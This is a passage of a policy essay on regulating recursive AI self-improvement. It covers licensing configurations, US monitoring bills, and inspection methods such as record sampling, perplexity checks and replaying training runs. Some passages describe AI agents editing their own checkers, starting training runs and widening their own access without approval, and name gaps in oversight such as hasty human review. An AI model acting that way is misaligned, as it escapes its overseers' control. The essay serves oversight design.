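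The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project on this question. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement (RSI), and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question looks more promising for a law, because lawmakers would only have to identify which arrangements of people and machines are dangerous, without settling what RSI is.

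Consider two companies that run the mathematics loop with the same model and the same problems. At one, people wrote the checker, a person approves each round, and the model can't start a training run. At the other, an agent chooses the problems, edits the checker and starts the next round overnight. Their data for the first round could be identical word for word. A rule about self-generated data would treat the companies alike, and a rule about computing power would too. A rule about configurations could separate them by requiring a licence whenever an AI system can do any of these things without a named person's approval:

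- start a training run that changes its own weights or those of a successor
- change the test that decides what enters training
- widen its own access to computers, data or money

Each approval would need a limit, such as a maximum number of training steps, so that a company couldn't approve one run and continue it indefinitely. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps would fit easily within a single approval. The rule would also need to apply only to systems above a minimum level of ability or access, because otherwise it would have required a licence to train AlphaGo Zero to play Go.

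### Bills that would monitor self-improvement

Other American bills would collect information before anyone decides on a ban. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would create a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) explains that the programme would have to assess, among other things, whether systems could modify themselves to get around human control. The bill went to a Senate committee the day Hawley introduced it.

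Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems do AI research on their own and would have to measure that ability directly in its pre-release tests. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the bill after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

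The Office of Rep. George Whitesides explains in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that evaluators could also request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work each company completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates. The amount of unreviewed work is a better measure than the source of the training data because it shows how much control people have given up. However, the power applies to companies that have testing agreements with the government, so a company might avoid it by not signing one.

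The figure can also easily overstate how carefully changes were reviewed. If an engineer approves 500 changes in an afternoon, all 500 count as reviewed, though the engineer had less than a minute for each. Anthropic says that Claude already writes code faster than people can review it, so this is a realistic concern. Evaluators should also ask how long reviewers spent on each change and how many they rejected. They could test the reviewers by inserting a few changes with known faults and counting how many are approved.

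A milder bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Obernolte and Whitesides bills have sponsors from both parties, which probably gives them a better chance of passing than either ban.

### What an inspector could find

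Any of these rules would be hard to enforce by monitoring only a company's computers, because a model reads a prompt and produces text both when it writes training data and when it answers customers. If each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week in 2025 received ten 500-token answers, that would be 2.5 trillion tokens a week. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that is 53 billion tokens, or about 2% of one week's ChatGPT output, which an inspector watching the volume of text or the electricity bill would not notice.

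Training is easier to detect than generating data because it always produces new weights. It also takes about three times as many operations per token, and training a large model keeps many chips exchanging updates. An inspector should therefore start with each new set of weights and work backwards. The company would record which earlier version the weights came from, every batch of data used, and who approved the run. For each batch, it would record which models wrote, graded or filtered the data, since any of these steps can introduce hidden traits.

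Inspectors can't check every batch, but a random sample can be enough. If a share q of the batches have false records and an inspector examines k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ,

as long as the inspector recognises it. With 1% of the records false, 300 checks give a 95% chance. If only one record in 1,000 is false, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks.

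Recognising a false record is harder. An inspector can trace a batch of text to an invoice, a web page or a log of the model's output. The inspector can also run the company's own models on the text and measure perplexity, which tends to be unusually low for text that one of those models wrote. This test is unreliable for short passages and reworded text, so it can show only which batches to examine more closely.

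Inspectors could also replay part of a training run by starting from a saved copy of the model, training it on the recorded data and checking whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. A large mismatch would suggest that the company had used undeclared data. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model as large as DeepSeek's takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so keeping 100 copies would cost little compared with training the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed, would similarly require companies to preserve model weights and records of a system's activity after certain incidents, according to Lieu's office. For self-training, that duty would have to begin before an incident, because a company may already have deleted the earlier versions by the time one occurs.

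Resident auditors could find activity missing from the records. They could compare the jobs on the company's computers with the declared training runs, ask engineers what a job was for, and notice when a team worked on rented machines elsewhere. They would have the most trouble monitoring agents that change their notes while in use, since this involves no training run, and agents that run on customers' computers.

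A law that tried to cover everyone would be mostly unenforceable, because inspectors could not stop people from training small public models at home. SEAL's trials with a 7-billion-weight model took under a minute each, and the methods are public. Khanna concentrates on four companies. The case for doing so is that only they have the computing power to train the most capable models. The list would need to grow as other companies caught up.

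### Objections to a ban

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and argues that where people draw the boundary around a system affects what they think it can do. This is a practical problem for a law because if two models write each other's training data, neither trains on its own output, yet the pair may improve just as a single model would. The Beijing signatories partly avoided this problem by including the creation of new systems. Salvaggio also quotes a technical paper that treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. A regulator could ask what that signal is and who checks it, without defining the self.

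He also doubts that RSI is close. In one study he cites, AI agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers and did the engineering well, but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. He argues that progress on problems with checkable answers doesn't show that models can choose what to study. If he is right, a narrow ban would block little useful work, since it would forbid something nobody can yet do. A broad ban would still stop a lot of useful training, so his doubts are a stronger argument against broad wording than against a ban itself.

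The objection that a ban would help foreign competitors is harder to answer. Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning by a wide margin, and Casar concedes that some critics reject a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Chinese developers already know how to train models on checked answers, because DeepSeek published one of the best-known methods. An American ban on such training would deprive American developers of an ordinary tool and do little for safety. A ban on unsupervised self-improvement would give up less today, but the objection is strongest in this more dangerous case, because a country that abstained could fall behind very quickly if self-improvement did cause an intelligence explosion.

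Competition with rivals doesn't justify running the self-improvement loop first, because winning is worth little if nobody can control the result, and a country with a large lead can delay somewhat and stay ahead. Both bills also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants a more measured approach than the Sanders and Casar bill, has called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between the American and Chinese presidents. Verification is the difficult part, and Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could help with it. If that worked, neither side would have to rely on the other's word. Until then, a licence that an agency can adjust as rivals advance seems safer than a permanent ban or no rule at all.

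Safety researchers also have reason to worry about a ban, because they use the same methods, as in Constitutional AI. If Khanna's ban covered such training, companies would have to stop until an agency approved the work, and at first no such agency would exist. The Sanders and Casar pause has a similar weakness, since it ends only when a new department is fully staffed. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law that created it, but it mostly merged existing agencies. The proposed department would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well, and an unsympathetic Congress could prolong the pause by withholding money.

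An exemption for anything a company calls safety work would be too generous, because better checkers also help to train more capable models. A temporary licence would be more sensible. An existing agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could approve self-training that corrects a named fault in an existing model if the company keeps the earlier version and tests whether the new one is more capable in dangerous areas. If it is, the company should not use or release the new version until the agency has reviewed it.
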